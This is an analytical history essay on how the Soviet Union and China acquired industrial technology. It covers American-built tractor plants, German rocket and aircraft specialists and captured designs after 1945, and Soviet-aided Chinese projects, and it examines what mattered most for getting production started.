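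In 1931 the plant met 59 per cent of its plan for tractors. In April 1932 its managers reported that it had reached its design capacity of 144 tractors a day. At that rate it would need about 278 working days to make 40,000, so they were using the old target rather than the Politburo's 50,000. From the opening in June 1930 to that report, start-up took about 22 months.

The real time was probably longer, because the plant seems to have made 144 tractors a day only during a good period. In 1932 as a whole it met only 72 per cent of its plan. According to *Soviet Motor Output* (Taranaki Daily News, 1932), Pravda, the party newspaper, put Stalingrad's production from its opening to 1 September 1932 at 37,000 tractors. The plant's overall output grew by 66 per cent in 1932. If tractor output grew at the same rate, these figures imply roughly 17,000 tractors in 1931 and 28,000 in 1932, when the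 plant would have been running at about 70 per cent of design capacity.

The plant also wore out its machines to reach this output. Its annual report for 1932 described equipment so worn that it was hard to believe it had been in use for only a year and a half or two. A forecaster looking only at output would miss this, because the cost of replacing the machines comes later.

### What went wrong, and how much of it was know-how

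The 41 tractors are weak evidence that drawings and machines are useless without tacit knowledge, because the rushed opening caused most of that first quarter's failure. The plant had only a quarter of its equipment in May and no working toolroom, so it would have made few tractors that summer even with a crew from Detroit.

The plant still had trouble after the machines arrived. The plan had been to send 82 people to American factories for training, but only 36 went, and they were not due back until 1931, when the plant had already been running for months. Most studied machining, assembly and toolmaking. The group included only one foundryman and one smith, and casting and stamping later produced the most scrap. Eight engineers had gone in 1928, but only three trained in their own speciality.

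A shortage of foreign currency was one reason for the cuts, but they were a poor way to save money. Each trainee received 187 dollars a month, so a year's allowance for the 46 who stayed at home would have cost about 103,000 dollars before fares, less than the price of four of those milling machines.

The best evidence on know-how comes from the Stalingrad foundry. The American journalist Anna Louise Strong described a foreman named McLean, who had run a foundry in the United States but had nothing to do at Stalingrad until a new shop chief, Verzhinsky, put him to work. Scrap then fell from 65–75 per cent to 10–19 per cent. Good castings rose from about 30 to about 85 per hundred poured, so the foundry nearly tripled its useful output without adding a furnace.

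Strong sympathised with the Soviet project, and McLean's effect is hard to separate from that of his new boss. The supply of iron may also have improved. Even so, a fall that large suggests that much of the scrap came from how people did the work. It also shows that a plant can hire someone with know-how and still fail to use it, since the managers had already paid for McLean before the scrap fell. According to The Observer, the plant brought over some 200 specialists before it had enough machines for them to work on, then moved them from department to department while some Soviet engineers treated them as intruders. One former director joked that a third of the Americans were pharmacists, a third were barbers and only the rest had anything to do with production.

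Poor steel was a separate problem that no foreman could have solved. The plant needed 260 different sections of metal. The local steelworks, Red October, accepted orders for 103 of them, and the plant's director said its steel was so bad that he did not dare put it under the dies. Other mills refused the order. When bars arrived too thick, the repair shop cut them to size on its big lathes, so the lathes were not available for repairing machines. Poor steel therefore caused some of the breakdowns that look like operators' mistakes.

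Bad housing drove out workers who had begun to learn their jobs. At the start of 1933, families had little more than two square metres of living space per person, and dozens of workers had earlier slept in the workshops. In November 1930, sewage got into the water intake and caused an outbreak of typhoid. Four recruitment drives had quotas totalling 10,500 workers, but only 2,404 of the recruits were still at the plant by April 1931. Drink and bad discipline caused some of the losses, but so did poor food and lodging. Each worker who left took what he had learned with him, and the foremen had to train the next one from the start. High turnover would have greatly reduced the benefit of better training.

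Political pressure made all of this worse. The director, V. I. Ivanov, toured the shops in the autumn of 1930 telling everyone to work faster, and said publicly that more scrap at the beginning would mean better and faster work later. That can be true if somebody studies the scrap, but at Stalingrad, managers sent the assembly line parts that inspectors had rejected, because they had no others. The workers, setters and foremen responsible for broken machines faced no consequences.

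Fear also made it harder to learn from the Americans, who often complained that Soviet engineers were too theoretical and would argue about why a practice could not work instead of trying it. Sutton suggests that this was partly self-protection, because if something went wrong and the secret police investigated, an engineer could defend a decision more easily by citing a textbook than by citing an American foreman's intuition. The same pressure distorted what plants reported. According to the American firm's chief engineer, Soviet staff at Zaporozhe temporarily rigged up a new rolling mill in December 1936, ran it for five hours and shut it down, so that the directors could telegraph Moscow that it was operating.

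Because of the haste, Stalingrad had made about 18,000 tractors by the end of 1931, when the original schedule called for none, though many of them were bad. Whether this justified wearing out the machines depends on how many of the tractors still worked by the next harvest, and the factory's production totals don't include that number.

### Three other tractor plants

Krasny Putilovets, an old engineering works in Leningrad, had started making tractors after buying only an American Fordson, which its engineers took apart and copied piece by piece in 1923. *Answering for Bacchanalia* (Black 2002) reports that the works made five tractors in the first year, 73 in the second, 422 in the third and more than 1,000 in 1927/28. One of the first five drove a few blocks in the 1924 May Day parade before it had to be towed away. The engineers removed many of the early defects, but the tractors never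 became reliable.

Moscow then set a target of 3,000 tractors for 1928/29. The director, Vasilii Grachev, thought this impossible, but the works made 3,050. It is unclear how much other factories contributed or how good the tractors were. The government concluded that its engineers had been too cautious and raised the next year's target to 12,000. Grachev had visited Ford with a delegation in 1929, and Ford's engineers had helped work out what making 10,000 a year would require: 317 more American machines, two shifts, and a new foundry and forge. The new foundry could not start until the second half of 1930. Earlier deliveries of machinery had come without assembly instructions, and some without cutting tools. The tractor shop had received equipment for 5,000 tractors a year, but the foundry and forge could supply enough for only 1,200.

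The works missed its monthly quota seven months in a row. In June 1930 the police arrested the technical director, V. L. Sablin, who had run the works day to day since 1923, along with the head of the tractor department and several engineers. The arrests removed people who had spent seven years learning to make this tractor, at the time the state most needed them.

Sutton counts the Fordson copy as a failure that Ford's engineers had to fix when they supervised the rebuilding of the works from 1929 to 1931. That is a fair judgement on output, since five years of reverse engineering produced about 1,000 tractors a year, and Stalingrad probably passed that within its first year. In late 1932, Commercial Motor's *New Light on the Soviet Industry* reported that the rebuilt works was expected to make 30,000 a year but had not yet reached full capacity.

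Reverse engineering was a slow way to make tractors, but it also trained some Soviet engineers well enough to make use of an American foreman. The commission that the government sent to find out what was wrong at Stalingrad included five engineers from Krasny Putilovets. Verzhinsky, who gave McLean his chance in the foundry, also came from Krasny Putilovets.

The Kharkov plant is the closest thing to a test of whether a second copy is faster. It made the same tractor as the Stalingrad plant, using its drawings, and Leon Swajian, who had been Calder's assistant at Stalingrad, ran the construction. The planners first meant to build it without foreigners but brought them in early. They could not copy the buildings exactly, because importing so much fabricated steel again would have cost too much and Soviet mills could not roll the same sections. Crawford describes the result as a hybrid, partly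 steel, partly reinforced concrete and partly steel on concrete foundations. Soviet architects routinely made such adjustments, which they called *priviazka*, or fitting a standard design to its site.

The Kharkov plant seems to have taken longer to build than Stalingrad. Work began nineteen days after Kahn's second contract was signed, which puts the start in early 1930. In September 1931 Swajian described the job as finished in Amtorg's review, so it took about twenty months. He still called it the fastest job of his career, since construction at River Rouge had gone on for more than a dozen years. Ford could buy parts from outside in the meantime, while Kharkov had to make nearly everything itself from the start.

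Production seems to have climbed faster at Kharkov than at Stalingrad. Moniacs' *Myths About the Monument to the First KhTZ Tractor*, from a Kharkiv website, gives 1931 as the Kharkov plant's first year of production. If production started around September, the plant took about twelve months to make the 10,100 tractors that Pravda credited to it. Stalingrad took about fifteen months to make its first 10,000, based on the estimates above and assuming that output rose steadily through 1931. The three-month difference is rough and depends heavily on Kharkov's starting date. If the plant had opened in the spring, it would have been no faster than Stalingrad.

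Kharkov's total may also understate how well its own people were doing. Pravda reported that the plant had almost stopped because Stalingrad wasn't delivering radiators. A second copy of a factory can learn from the first, but Kharkov also relied on Stalingrad for parts.

A later attempt at copying, at Chelyabinsk in the Urals, went much worse. The builders began in 1930 without foreign help, again using Stalingrad as the model. In March 1931, 35 of the plant's engineers and economists wrote to the press that the plant was on the verge of total collapse. The walls of the machine and assembly shops, for example, were too weak to carry hoisting gear. The government called in Americans, including Calder, but when Carmody visited in 1931, Calder was "sitting it out" because no steel had come and work had been stopped for months.

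The tractor was a Caterpillar. The Soviet press said that Caterpillar had refused a contract, and that a Soviet representative in Detroit had bought one of its tractors, taken it apart in his office and designed the plant around it. Sutton finds this an unlikely way to design a factory, and one American engineer at the works had seen Caterpillar drawings there. Former Caterpillar employees ran a pilot plant. The main factory started in June 1933. In December, Commercial Motor reported that it had made 40 tractors in its first month and was expected to make 2,000 in its first year. The original plan was for 50,000 a year.

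| Plant | Source of the design | Foreign help | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krasny Putilovets | A Fordson that its engineers took apart | None at first, Ford engineers from 1929 | 5 in the first year, 3,050 in 1928/29 |
| Stalingrad | American plant design and machines | More than 300 Americans in May 1930 | 41 in July to September 1930, 37,000 in all by September 1932 |
| Kharkov | Stalingrad's drawings, with changes | Foreign specialists from an early stage | 10,100 by September 1932 |
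| Chelyabinsk | A Caterpillar, reportedly taken apart | None at first, Americans from 1931 | 40 in June 1933, its first month |

The Chelyabinsk plant took three years to produce a tractor, even though it had Stalingrad's example to follow. It was making a different machine in a remote place, and it began without the people who had built the Stalingrad plant. Kharkov made the same tractor as Stalingrad and had some of those people. The comparison covers too few plants to be more than suggestive, but it fits Teece's finding that experience with the same process makes a transfer cheaper.

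### Dependence on the West, or learning from it

Sutton draws a much larger conclusion from these cases, that Western technical assistance was the main cause of Soviet growth. He searched for major technology of Soviet origin between 1930 and 1945, found only a synthetic rubber, a type of boiler and a handful of lesser designs, and argues that everything else came from the West. He also scored industries from 0 to 10 for the assistance they received and compared the scores with their growth rates. Bicycle production scored 10 and grew by 23 per cent a year from 1928 to 1955, while vodka and felt boot production used no foreign technology and hardly grew.

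Sutton's evidence on where the designs came from is hard to dispute, but his inference that foreign help caused growth is weaker. He assigned the scores himself, and the industries that received foreign engineers generally also received money, materials and the best workers, because the state gave them priority. Vodka production, for example, would probably have grown slowly even with American consultants. Sutton answers that the match with official priorities was loose, and the bicycle industry supports him, but a few exceptions don't remove the problem.

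Michael Dohan reviewed Sutton's earlier volume, *Western Technology and Soviet Economic Development, 1917 to 1930*. He praised its data but called its main thesis unsubstantiated. He pointed out that Russia had also depended on Western technology before 1917, so socialism alone could hardly explain the dependence. He suggested investigating the opposite reading, that the scale of the borrowing showed how well a backward socialist economy could speed up the transfer and absorption of advanced technology.

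The two readings are partly about different things. Sutton's score measures where a technology came from, and he says it leaves out how Soviet staff ran a plant after installation. A country can invent nothing and still become good at running what it has bought. For estimating output from a known design, skill at running plants matters much more than inventiveness. Sutton also credits Soviet engineers with converting Western machines to metric measurements and then reproducing them, which he says took a good deal of ingenuity.

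Markevich and Santavirta have the best evidence on whether foreign experts made a lasting difference. Between 1931 and 1933, more than 5,000 Finns from the United States and Canada came to work in Soviet Karelia, on the Finnish border, many of them in forestry. Markevich and Santavirta compare wood-processing enterprises that received these workers with similar enterprises in Karelia and a neighbouring region that received none, before and after the workers came. Output per worker had followed similar trends in both groups during the 1920s, but then rose by about 60 per cent in the enterprises with foreign workers, relative to the others.

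The gain took two years to appear and lasted until the data end in 1938, by which time many of the foreigners had gone home or fallen victim to Stalin's purges. It was larger where local people had more education and where they spoke a language close to Finnish, as absorptive capacity would predict. The newcomers also taught deliberately. One forestry course gave about 200 hours of theory and 600 hours of practice, and around 500 students had become junior managers by the end of 1935. At Stalingrad, by contrast, many Americans spoke no Russian and the site had too few competent interpreters, at least at first.

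The Finns brought axes, saws, trucks and tractors, so the 60 per cent includes the effect of better tools. A sawmill is also much easier to learn than a tractor plant, with fewer departments that can halt one another's work. The result makes it credible that know-how remained after the foreigners left, but the size of the gain probably doesn't apply to Stalingrad.

The number of foreigners there fell from about 300 in the spring of 1930 to 184 in September 1931 and 147 at the start of 1933, and output rose throughout. According to Sutton, most foreign engineers in the country had left by mid-1932. In some industries Soviet engineers took over fairly completely. They had their own blast furnace design by 1937 or 1938, and the Leningrad turbine works, whose British engineers left in 1933, was doing some independent work by the war. In other industries they could not take over, and the state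 abandoned its attempt to make diesel engines for locomotives in 1937. The state also signed a second round of contracts with Western firms from about 1936, for oil refineries, steel mills and an aircraft plant.

The car plant at Gorky shows the limits of what Soviet workers and engineers had learned. With many Americans on site, its workers learned to build an exact copy of the 1930 Ford. In 1935 the plant switched, without that help, to a new model that Soviet engineers had adapted from the 1934 Ford. More than a year and a half later, it was still making fewer cars a day than it had made of the old model.

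## Taking machines and specialists by force: Soviet removals from Germany after 1945

In the 1930s the Soviet Union had to pay foreign firms for machines and engineers. In 1945 its army occupied eastern Germany, which had a large part of the German aircraft, rocket, optical and chemical industries, and it could take what it wanted without a contract. The war had killed about 27 million Soviet people and ruined much of the country's industry, so Soviet leaders regarded the removals as compensation as well as a source of technology. What the Soviets had to work from varied considerably by product. They had hardware, documents and people for the German V-2 rocket, but only the aircraft itself for an American bomber, so comparing the results gives some idea of how much each of these helps.

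### Dismantling the factories

The State Defence Committee, Stalin's war cabinet, ordered removals by decree. The industrial ministries sent representatives who chose plants and worked with the military authorities to dismantle and ship them. Disputes over ownership followed. The arrangement encouraged ministries to grab equipment early, because a ministry that waited until it had a building ready for a machine might lose the machine to another ministry.

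According to a CIA report on the Soviet zone, the Soviets dismantled plants in every branch of industry. They mainly chose plants that made machine tools, machinery and vehicles, but they also stripped steelworks, brown coal mines, paper mills and sugar factories, and even took presses from brickyards and frame saws from small sawmills. At first they destroyed equipment they had no use for.

Lotysz, in *Factories on rails*, gives two reasons why the Soviets hurried. The more they took, the less the Western powers could demand from the Soviet zone as reparations. The Soviets were also tearing up the railway that had to carry the goods, and by 1947 they had removed about 12,000 kilometres of track, half of what the zone had.

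To dismantle a factory properly, somebody has to label the parts, keep the jigs with their machines, grease the bearings and record how everything fitted together, and a crew working against the clock will skip some of it. Some machinery also rusted in the open while it waited for wagons or a roof. Suppose that each of fifty machines on a production line has an independent 95 per cent chance of arriving complete and usable. The chance that all fifty do is about 8 per cent, so even modest losses can leave most lines short of something. A general-purpose lathe is useful on its own, which may be one reason machine tools were so popular.

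There are no reliable figures for how much of the removed equipment ever ran again, and the total amount taken is also uncertain. An anonymous article, *Which factories were exported to the USSR from Germany after the war*, attributes a count of 2,885 factories to the Soviet trophy administration. Even if that count is right, it includes a sawmill and a steelworks as one factory each. It also doesn't measure how many factories the Soviet Union gained, so a forecast that added 2,885 plants to Soviet capacity would be badly wrong.

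The Soviets could dismantle a plant carefully when they had a specific use for it. Time's *International Boardinghouse Reach* describes Russian engineers taking down a power station in the American zone "hastily but with loving care". The American reparations surveyor quoted in the article accused the Soviets of halting two billion dollars' worth of industry in Manchuria, and German towns had similar losses. Workers at stripped plants in Germany lost their jobs when food and housing were already short.

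### From design bureaus in Germany to deportation

The Soviets at first left German specialists where they were and put them back to work. Rocketry is the best-documented example. The V-2 (A-4 to its designers) was the first long-range ballistic missile. Concentration camp prisoners had built it in tunnels near Nordhausen, where Soviet soldiers found the remains of thousands of prisoners. American troops had reached the tunnels first. Harrison (2000), in *New postwar branches of defence industry (1)*, reports that the Americans shipped out roughly 100 missiles and 14 tons of documents, and that most of the leading designers left with them.

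The Soviets found ten complete V-2s. They recovered many of the missing papers from a shipment stranded in Prague, and recruited about 200 specialists around Nordhausen for a new institute called Rabe. They included Helmut Gröttrup, a guidance expert and the only senior member of the original team who stayed. According to Harrison, a decisive reason was that the Americans would not let him keep working in Germany.

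The institute's first job was to write down what the Germans knew. According to a history published by the US Department of Defense, the results included acceptance specifications, manufacturing procedures, and studies of ballistics and stability. Gröttrup's people also bartered food, tobacco and alcohol for components, because many of the original suppliers were now in the British and American zones. By the spring of 1946, about 1,200 German rocket specialists were working for the Soviets in Germany.

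This method had clear advantages, since the Germans were near their old colleagues and suppliers and had some reason to cooperate. But they knew that their knowledge was their only bargaining power, and according to Harrison they became reluctant to share it. They also lived close to the western zones and could leave. The work was hard to keep secret, and weapons research in Germany was awkward for a Soviet government that was demanding the country's demilitarisation.

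In May 1946 Stalin signed a decree that assigned Soviet specialists to work alongside each German and learn what he knew. Chertok recalls in *Rockets and People* that Rabe, which he had helped to run, soon became the control-systems branch of a larger institute and had to prepare for many Soviet arrivals. The decree also required the ministries to have housing ready in the Soviet Union for several hundred Germans by 15 October, but nobody told the Germans about this.

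The operation, code-named Osoaviakhim, began in the early hours of 22 October 1946. The security official Ivan Serov had ordered the heads of the design organisations to secretly list their most useful people. According to Aviation of World War II, a website on aircraft history, he had 2,500 counterintelligence officers to help him, and the people on the lists were to be taken whether or not they wanted to go. Armed soldiers came to their homes and told them that they and their families were leaving. Gröttrup was at a party with his Soviet colleagues. According to a printed notice for the deportees, the journey would take three or four weeks and they would, for the time being, work for five years.

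Counts of the deportees vary. Serov's list had 2,200 names, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow*. Of these, 1,250 worked on aircraft, and the others worked in rocketry, electronics, radar, chemistry or nuclear technology. Harrison puts the number of specialists at 3,000 to 3,500. Lotysz quotes an American officer who reported that month that 10,000 German workers were on their way to Russia by rail and another 5,000 were in camps awaiting transport.

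Families may explain much of the difference. The 152 rocket specialists travelled in a party of 495, and at that ratio 2,200 to 3,500 specialists would mean roughly 7,000 to 11,000 people. Harrison also cites a figure of 200,000 German scientific workers and relatives in the Soviet Union by 1948. That is so far above the other counts that it probably covers a much wider group or is wrong.

Most of the atomic specialists had gone to the Soviet Union in 1945. CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent* gives the number of technicians recruited for atomic work as well over a hundred.

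The Soviets split up some groups of specialists on arrival. CIA's *Surveys of Soviet Installations* describes chemists from the Leuna works who were sent to Moscow, Dzerzhinsk and Sestroretsk, with only 11 men in the Sestroretsk group. About 150 rocket specialists joined NII-88, the new missile institute near Moscow, but the Soviets gradually moved them to Gorodomlya, an island in a lake some 240 kilometres away. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the purpose was to employ them while keeping them apart from the institute's main work. The first 73 specialists and their families lived in six wooden buildings, at first without running water or sewers.

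The German specialists were well paid. A German with a doctorate earned 6,000 roubles a month, as much as Sergei Korolev, the chief Soviet missile designer, and more than twice as much as Korolev's deputy. But the Germans could not move about freely, the authorities read their letters, and nobody would tell them when or whether they could go home. The last of the rocket group returned by the end of 1953. Deutschlandmuseum's *Operation Ossawakim* gives four to eight years as the usual stay, but notes that many people returned only in 1958.

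### Copying the rocket

Work in the Soviet Union began with launches of the V-2. In October and November 1947, a joint team fired eleven, some assembled in Germany and some at NII-88. Five reached their targets, about the same rate as the Germans had achieved in the war. The next step was the R-1, a near copy made from Soviet materials and components. Korolev warned his superiors that building it would take more than copying German technology and substituting Soviet materials.

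He was right, because the documents gave the composition of an alloy but the Soviet Union often had no plant that could make it. RussianSpaceWeb notes that Soviet industry had to recreate the production process for most of the German alloys, and that flight control was one of the main obstacles. Factories also had to learn to make large sheets of special steel, new relays, sensors and cables, and equipment for handling liquid oxygen. About fifty research institutes and factories took part. A captured missile was a poor guide to this work, because an engineer can measure and test a relay from a V-2 without learning how to make a thousand that survive the vibration of a launch.

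Conditions at NII-88 made things worse. The roofs leaked, there was often no heating, and at least half the design staff were waiting for a single room for their families. Many people left, as they had at the Stalingrad tractor plant. At least 1,832 left NII-88 in 1946.

The R-1 first flew in September 1948, a little over three years after the Soviets took over the tunnels, and veered wildly off course. Harrison counts seven of that autumn's twelve launches as reaching the target, but by the stricter standard of landing inside the designated 16-by-8-kilometre area, only one did. The army accepted the R-1 for service in November 1950, more than five years after the capture. The Germans had begun planning the V-2 in 1936 and were mass-producing it by the end of 1944. If acceptance by the army and mass production are roughly comparable milestones, having a working design, documents and many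 of the people saved the Soviets about three of the eight years the Germans had needed.

### Copying the bomber

The other large copying project had no foreign teachers. In 1944 American crews bombing Japan in B-29s, the most advanced bombers of the war, made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East, and the Soviets kept the aircraft. In mid-1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy them. The Soviet air force wanted such a bomber but, according to Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, did not expect a Soviet-designed one to enter service before the early 1950s.

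Reverse engineering an aircraft is slow, methodical work. Tupolev's team took one B-29 apart, kept a second intact for reference, and flew a third to train crews, according to Warfare History Network. Engineers had to measure and weigh each part, identify its material, draw it, and find a Soviet factory that could make it. They produced 105,000 drawings in total, according to Wikipedia's *Tupolev Tu-4*.

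Much of what a maker knew is missing from the finished part. Suppose a pin measures 20.03 millimetres. The American drawing may have allowed anything from 19.95 to 20.05, or the maker may have fitted the pin carefully to its hole, and the copier cannot tell which. If he sets the limits too tight, the factory scraps good pins, and if he sets them too loose, some pins will not fit. A second and third aircraft help a little, because differences between them show where the original makers tolerated variation. Heat treatment and the order of assembly are even harder to work out.

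Soviet engineers also had trouble matching the B-29's materials. Its skin was a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick, but Soviet mills rolled sheet in metric sizes. Mike's Research's *Soviet Tupolev Tu-4 Bomber* (2023) reports that the engineers used thicknesses between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres instead. Using 1.8-millimetre sheet throughout would have made the skin about 13 per cent heavier, but thinner sheet was weaker, so they had to recalculate the structure and accept smaller safety margins than Soviet rules normally required. The finished prototype weighed only 340 kilograms more than a B-29, a difference of less than 1 per cent.

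The team avoided what might have been the hardest job by using a Soviet engine instead of copying the B-29's. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the engine, designed by Arkady Shvetsov, kept the B-29's turbocompressor and heat-resistant bearings. The bomber, named the Tu-4, also had Soviet guns and turrets. Even a project famous for faithful copying therefore used Soviet designs where they were already good enough.

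According to Nuclear Companion's *Tupolev Tu-4 Production*, the Kazan factory received the manufacturing drawings in April 1946 and produced its first Tu-4 on 28 February 1947. That was ten months after the drawings arrived and about twenty months after Stalin's order. The aircraft first flew in May, and flight tests went on through 1949, so the project took longer than the date of the first aircraft suggests. Kazan eventually reached 15 aircraft a month, and CBS News' *Piece By Piece* gives a total of about 850 from all the factories.

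A second factory, in Kuibyshev, received its orders in 1947 and flew its first Tu-4 in February 1949, at least thirteen months later and possibly more than two years later. Kuibyshev had completed drawings and another Soviet plant to learn from, but it still took longer than Kazan had taken to get from drawings to a first aircraft. Kazan probably got scarce parts first. It also had a deadline from Stalin, which may have mattered more than anything Kuibyshev could learn from Kazan.

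### Moving a camera line

American troops occupied Jena, the home of the lens maker Carl Zeiss, before the Soviets did, and took many of the firm's leading people west. The Soviets later stripped much of the Jena works and deported some of the remaining specialists.

The Soviets also wanted the Contax, a precision camera that the related firm Zeiss Ikon had made in Dresden. Bombing had wrecked the Dresden works, so German staff first had to recreate the drawings and tooling and set up a working line in Germany. The Soviets then moved the line to the Arsenal factory in Kiev, which was selling the camera as the Kiev by the end of the 1940s. Early examples contained German parts. Running the line before moving it let the Soviets find missing tools while the people who knew the camera were still there.

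The Zeiss works in Jena resumed production with new machines because most of its workforce had stayed. This recovery is evidence against measuring what a country gains or loses by counting machines.

| Product | What the Soviets had | First Soviet-made example | Main causes of delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-1 rocket | V-2s, documents and German specialists | Autumn 1948, in service 1950 | Alloys, guidance equipment, new suppliers |
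| Tu-4 bomber | B-29s to take apart | February 1947, tests until 1949 | Metric sheet, new alloys, long testing |
| Kiev camera | Tooling, parts and German staff | Late 1940s | Recreating tooling lost in the war |

Tupolev's copy of the American B-29 bomber was ready sooner than Korolev's copy of the German V-2 rocket, even though only Korolev could consult engineers who had worked on the original. The Soviet Union had been building aircraft in large numbers for years, some of them under American licences, while its largest liquid-fuelled rocket engine in 1945 had a small fraction of the V-2's thrust. Tupolev could also use a Soviet engine instead of copying the American one, but Korolev had no Soviet guidance system to fall back on. Prior experience and suppliers seem to have mattered more than access to the original makers, though foreign engineers could still have helped.

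### How much the Germans contributed

Soviet accounts of the missile programme stressed domestic work from the 1930s and gave the Germans little credit. Harrison points out that even Grigori Tokaty, a Soviet specialist who had defected to Britain and could write freely, did the same. But the frankest of the Soviet participants conceded an important point about output, that the Germans had been the first to create a missile industry based on mass production.

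Antony Sutton credited Western originals, as he had for the tractor plants. Ulrich Albrecht, a German historian whom Harrison cites, argues that adapting a foreign technology to Soviet conditions usually took a major research effort, and that copying without it usually failed. In his view, "add-on" engineering describes the process better than reverse engineering.

The German specialists had good reason to think they mattered, at least at first. When the second V-2 launched from Soviet soil went badly off course, two of them, Kurt Magnus and Johannes Hoch, were instrumental in finding the guidance fault. Gröttrup's group also designed a missile with a 600-kilometre range, not knowing that Korolev was planning a similar one.

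But the Soviets never built Gröttrup's missile. Dmitry Ustinov, the armaments minister, had told him that he could not afford to build two competing designs. Korolev had spent six years as a prisoner on false charges while the Germans built what he had dreamed of, and he was unwilling to work under them or let them into his own project. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Soviets Run Their Missile Program* says that the Soviets gave the Germans some specific problems to check their own work, but told them nothing about that work. A close-knit team had created the V-2, and Harrison argues that isolation, suspicion and arbitrary reassignments destroyed the trust the team depended on.

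Harrison concludes that the Soviets gained most from learning that a large missile would work. He ranks the hardware and documents second and the specialists last, because the Soviet Union already had able rocket engineers, but they had never imagined a V-2. His ranking is persuasive as an explanation of how the Soviet Union became a missile power, but less so as a guide to starting production, because German specialists wrote many of the manufacturing procedures that he counts among the documents. The specialists probably did their most useful work at Rabe in 1945 and 1946, while they were still living in Germany.

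The Soviets could force German specialists to answer questions more easily than they could force them to help. Officials could order Gröttrup to explain a guidance circuit, but not to mention something he didn't know was important. He might have noticed it on the shop floor while working beside someone who was doing the job wrong, but after 1948 the Soviets kept him on an island. Deportation also cut the Germans off from the suppliers they had been bartering with, and the Soviets could not have seized those firms without seizing much of western Germany.

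The number of materials and components that domestic suppliers cannot yet make is therefore likely to predict how long it takes to copy a captured design better than the number of captured engineers. The delay also leaves behind suppliers that have learned the work. Korolev's longer-range missile, the R-2, used a stretched version of the same design, and Harrison dates its first successful tests to the middle of 1949, less than a year after the R-1 first flew. That was much quicker than the Gorky car plant had managed with its first new model after the Americans left, though the comparison favors the rocket builders, who needed only a handful of working missiles, while Gorky had to turn out cars every day.

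## Learning from an ally's engineers and then losing them: China's Soviet-aided projects

The Soviet army also stripped factories in Manchuria, in north-eastern China. Japan had occupied the region in the early 1930s and built up mines, railways and steelworks there to supply its war industries. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) cites a 1946 American report that put the loss of capacity at 50 to 100 per cent in steel and 80 to 90 per cent in coal. Within a few years the Soviet government was helping China rebuild some of these works and copy more than a hundred Soviet plants, with Soviet engineers on site to teach the staff.

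The Soviet Union called its engineers home in July 1960. By then some plants had received both machines and training, some only machines, and some neither, so comparing their later records gives an unusually direct measure of what training adds to good equipment.

### The Japanese engineers who stayed

The Communists who took power in 1949 had little experience of running industry. King (2016), in *Reconstructing China*, estimates that they had at most a few hundred Soviet technicians to draw on before late 1952. They also had at least 2,400 Japanese technicians and skilled workers, by King's count, among the Japanese still living in the north-east. Party officials put that population at 34,000 in September 1949 and later revised the estimate to about 21,000.

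Only 305 to 350 Japanese lived in the steel city of Anshan. If about a third of them were technicians or skilled workers, as in the region as a whole, Anshan would have had a little over a hundred. Even so few could help restart old equipment without first having to learn it, because Japanese technicians had spent years building, repairing and managing the region's plants.

Japanese workers also taught new methods. At the Hegang coal mine, they introduced longwall mining, which removes the coal face in a single slice, and other mines in the region adopted it. A Japanese metallurgist and his colleagues developed a drill that party officials credited with raising one department's mining output by 40 per cent. That figure may be too high, because these reports come from the committee responsible for putting the Japanese to work, which had a reason to stress successes.

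Workers' experience under the Japanese could also make them resist Soviet methods. In October 1949 the People's Daily, the national newspaper, described an old railway worker in Dalian whose storage tanks leaked because his rivets kept failing. A Soviet technician told him to heat the tanks before riveting, because metal contracts in the cold. The worker refused even after more than a dozen explanations, because the Japanese had run the railway for forty years without doing so. The newspaper wanted its readers to admire Soviet methods and may have embellished the story. Still, it shows a plausible limit to absorptive capacity, because experience helps a worker less when a new method contradicts what he already does.

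Once Soviet help increased, the Chinese authorities replaced the Japanese engineers and barred them from operating the new Soviet machines, fearing they would spy for Japan or the United States. Most had returned to Japan by 1953. Anshan later passed on know-how by sending skilled workers to new plants in other regions.

### What the Soviet Union supplied

China and the Soviet Union signed a treaty of alliance in February 1950 and agreed on the industrial projects in batches over the next seven years. People still call them the 156 Projects, after the number first planned, although Giorcelli and Li find 139 in the final list and Heblich, Seror and colleagues (2026) count 149 in *Industrial clusters in the long run*. Most were in heavy industry. *Engineering the Socialist World*, a conference paper on the programme, lists 25 collieries, 25 power plants and 24 machine works. The twenty steel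 projects were clusters containing 304 separately managed plants.

The whole programme cost about 20 billion yuan at 1955 prices, equal to nearly 46 per cent of China's GDP in 1949. The Soviet Union gave no grants. It lent China 300 million dollars, a tenth of what the Chinese had asked for, and charged world market prices for the machinery.

Soviet factories supplied more than half of the equipment, and some of it was very advanced. The blast furnaces at Anshan, Wuhan and Baotou were among the best in the world, and some Soviet steelworks did not have them yet. Their newness was also a drawback, because Teece found that a process is cheaper to transfer when it is older and many firms already use it, and even the Soviet instructors were new to these machines.

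Soviet experts trained three groups inside the Chinese plants. Engineers took classes in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and heard lectures on organisation, technology and planning. Production supervisors learned operational planning, statistics, quality control and how to manage workers. Skilled technicians learned to operate the new machines. Much of this was codified knowledge that a school could have taught, but the experts could also correct people as they worked, because they stayed in a plant for about three years on average, or at least planned to. They also changed routines, for example by requiring the outgoing shift to inspect its machines and hand them over in good condition so that the next shift could start at once.

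Estimates of how many experts came differ widely. Soviet foreign ministry statistics list 5,092 technical personnel between 1952 and 1959, while Heblich and colleagues give 20,000 at the peak. If the experts were spread evenly over 139 projects, each project would have had about 37 by the lower figure or 144 by the higher. Stalingrad had about 300 Americans in the spring of 1930, so the Chinese plants probably had fewer foreign teachers each, although the average project was a group of plants with about 40,000 workers.

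### Training for Luoyang in Kharkov

About 80,000 Chinese students also trained at Soviet universities and technical institutes, and some Chinese plants sent workers to the Soviet factory they were copying. The best-described case is the tractor plant at Luoyang in central China. Khasnulina (2023) reconstructs this case in *City of Red Tractors* from contracts and interviews with former workers.

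In the 1950s a Kharkov design institute reproduced several parts of the Kharkov tractor plant for a new plant at Luoyang. The Kharkov plant had itself used the Stalingrad plant's drawings in 1930. The Soviet and Chinese governments signed the agreement for Luoyang in 1953, for 15,000 tractors a year. The tractor was the DT-54, a tracked machine that broke down easily but was easy to repair. Kharkov built its 100,000th DT-54 in 1954, so this time the teachers knew the product well.

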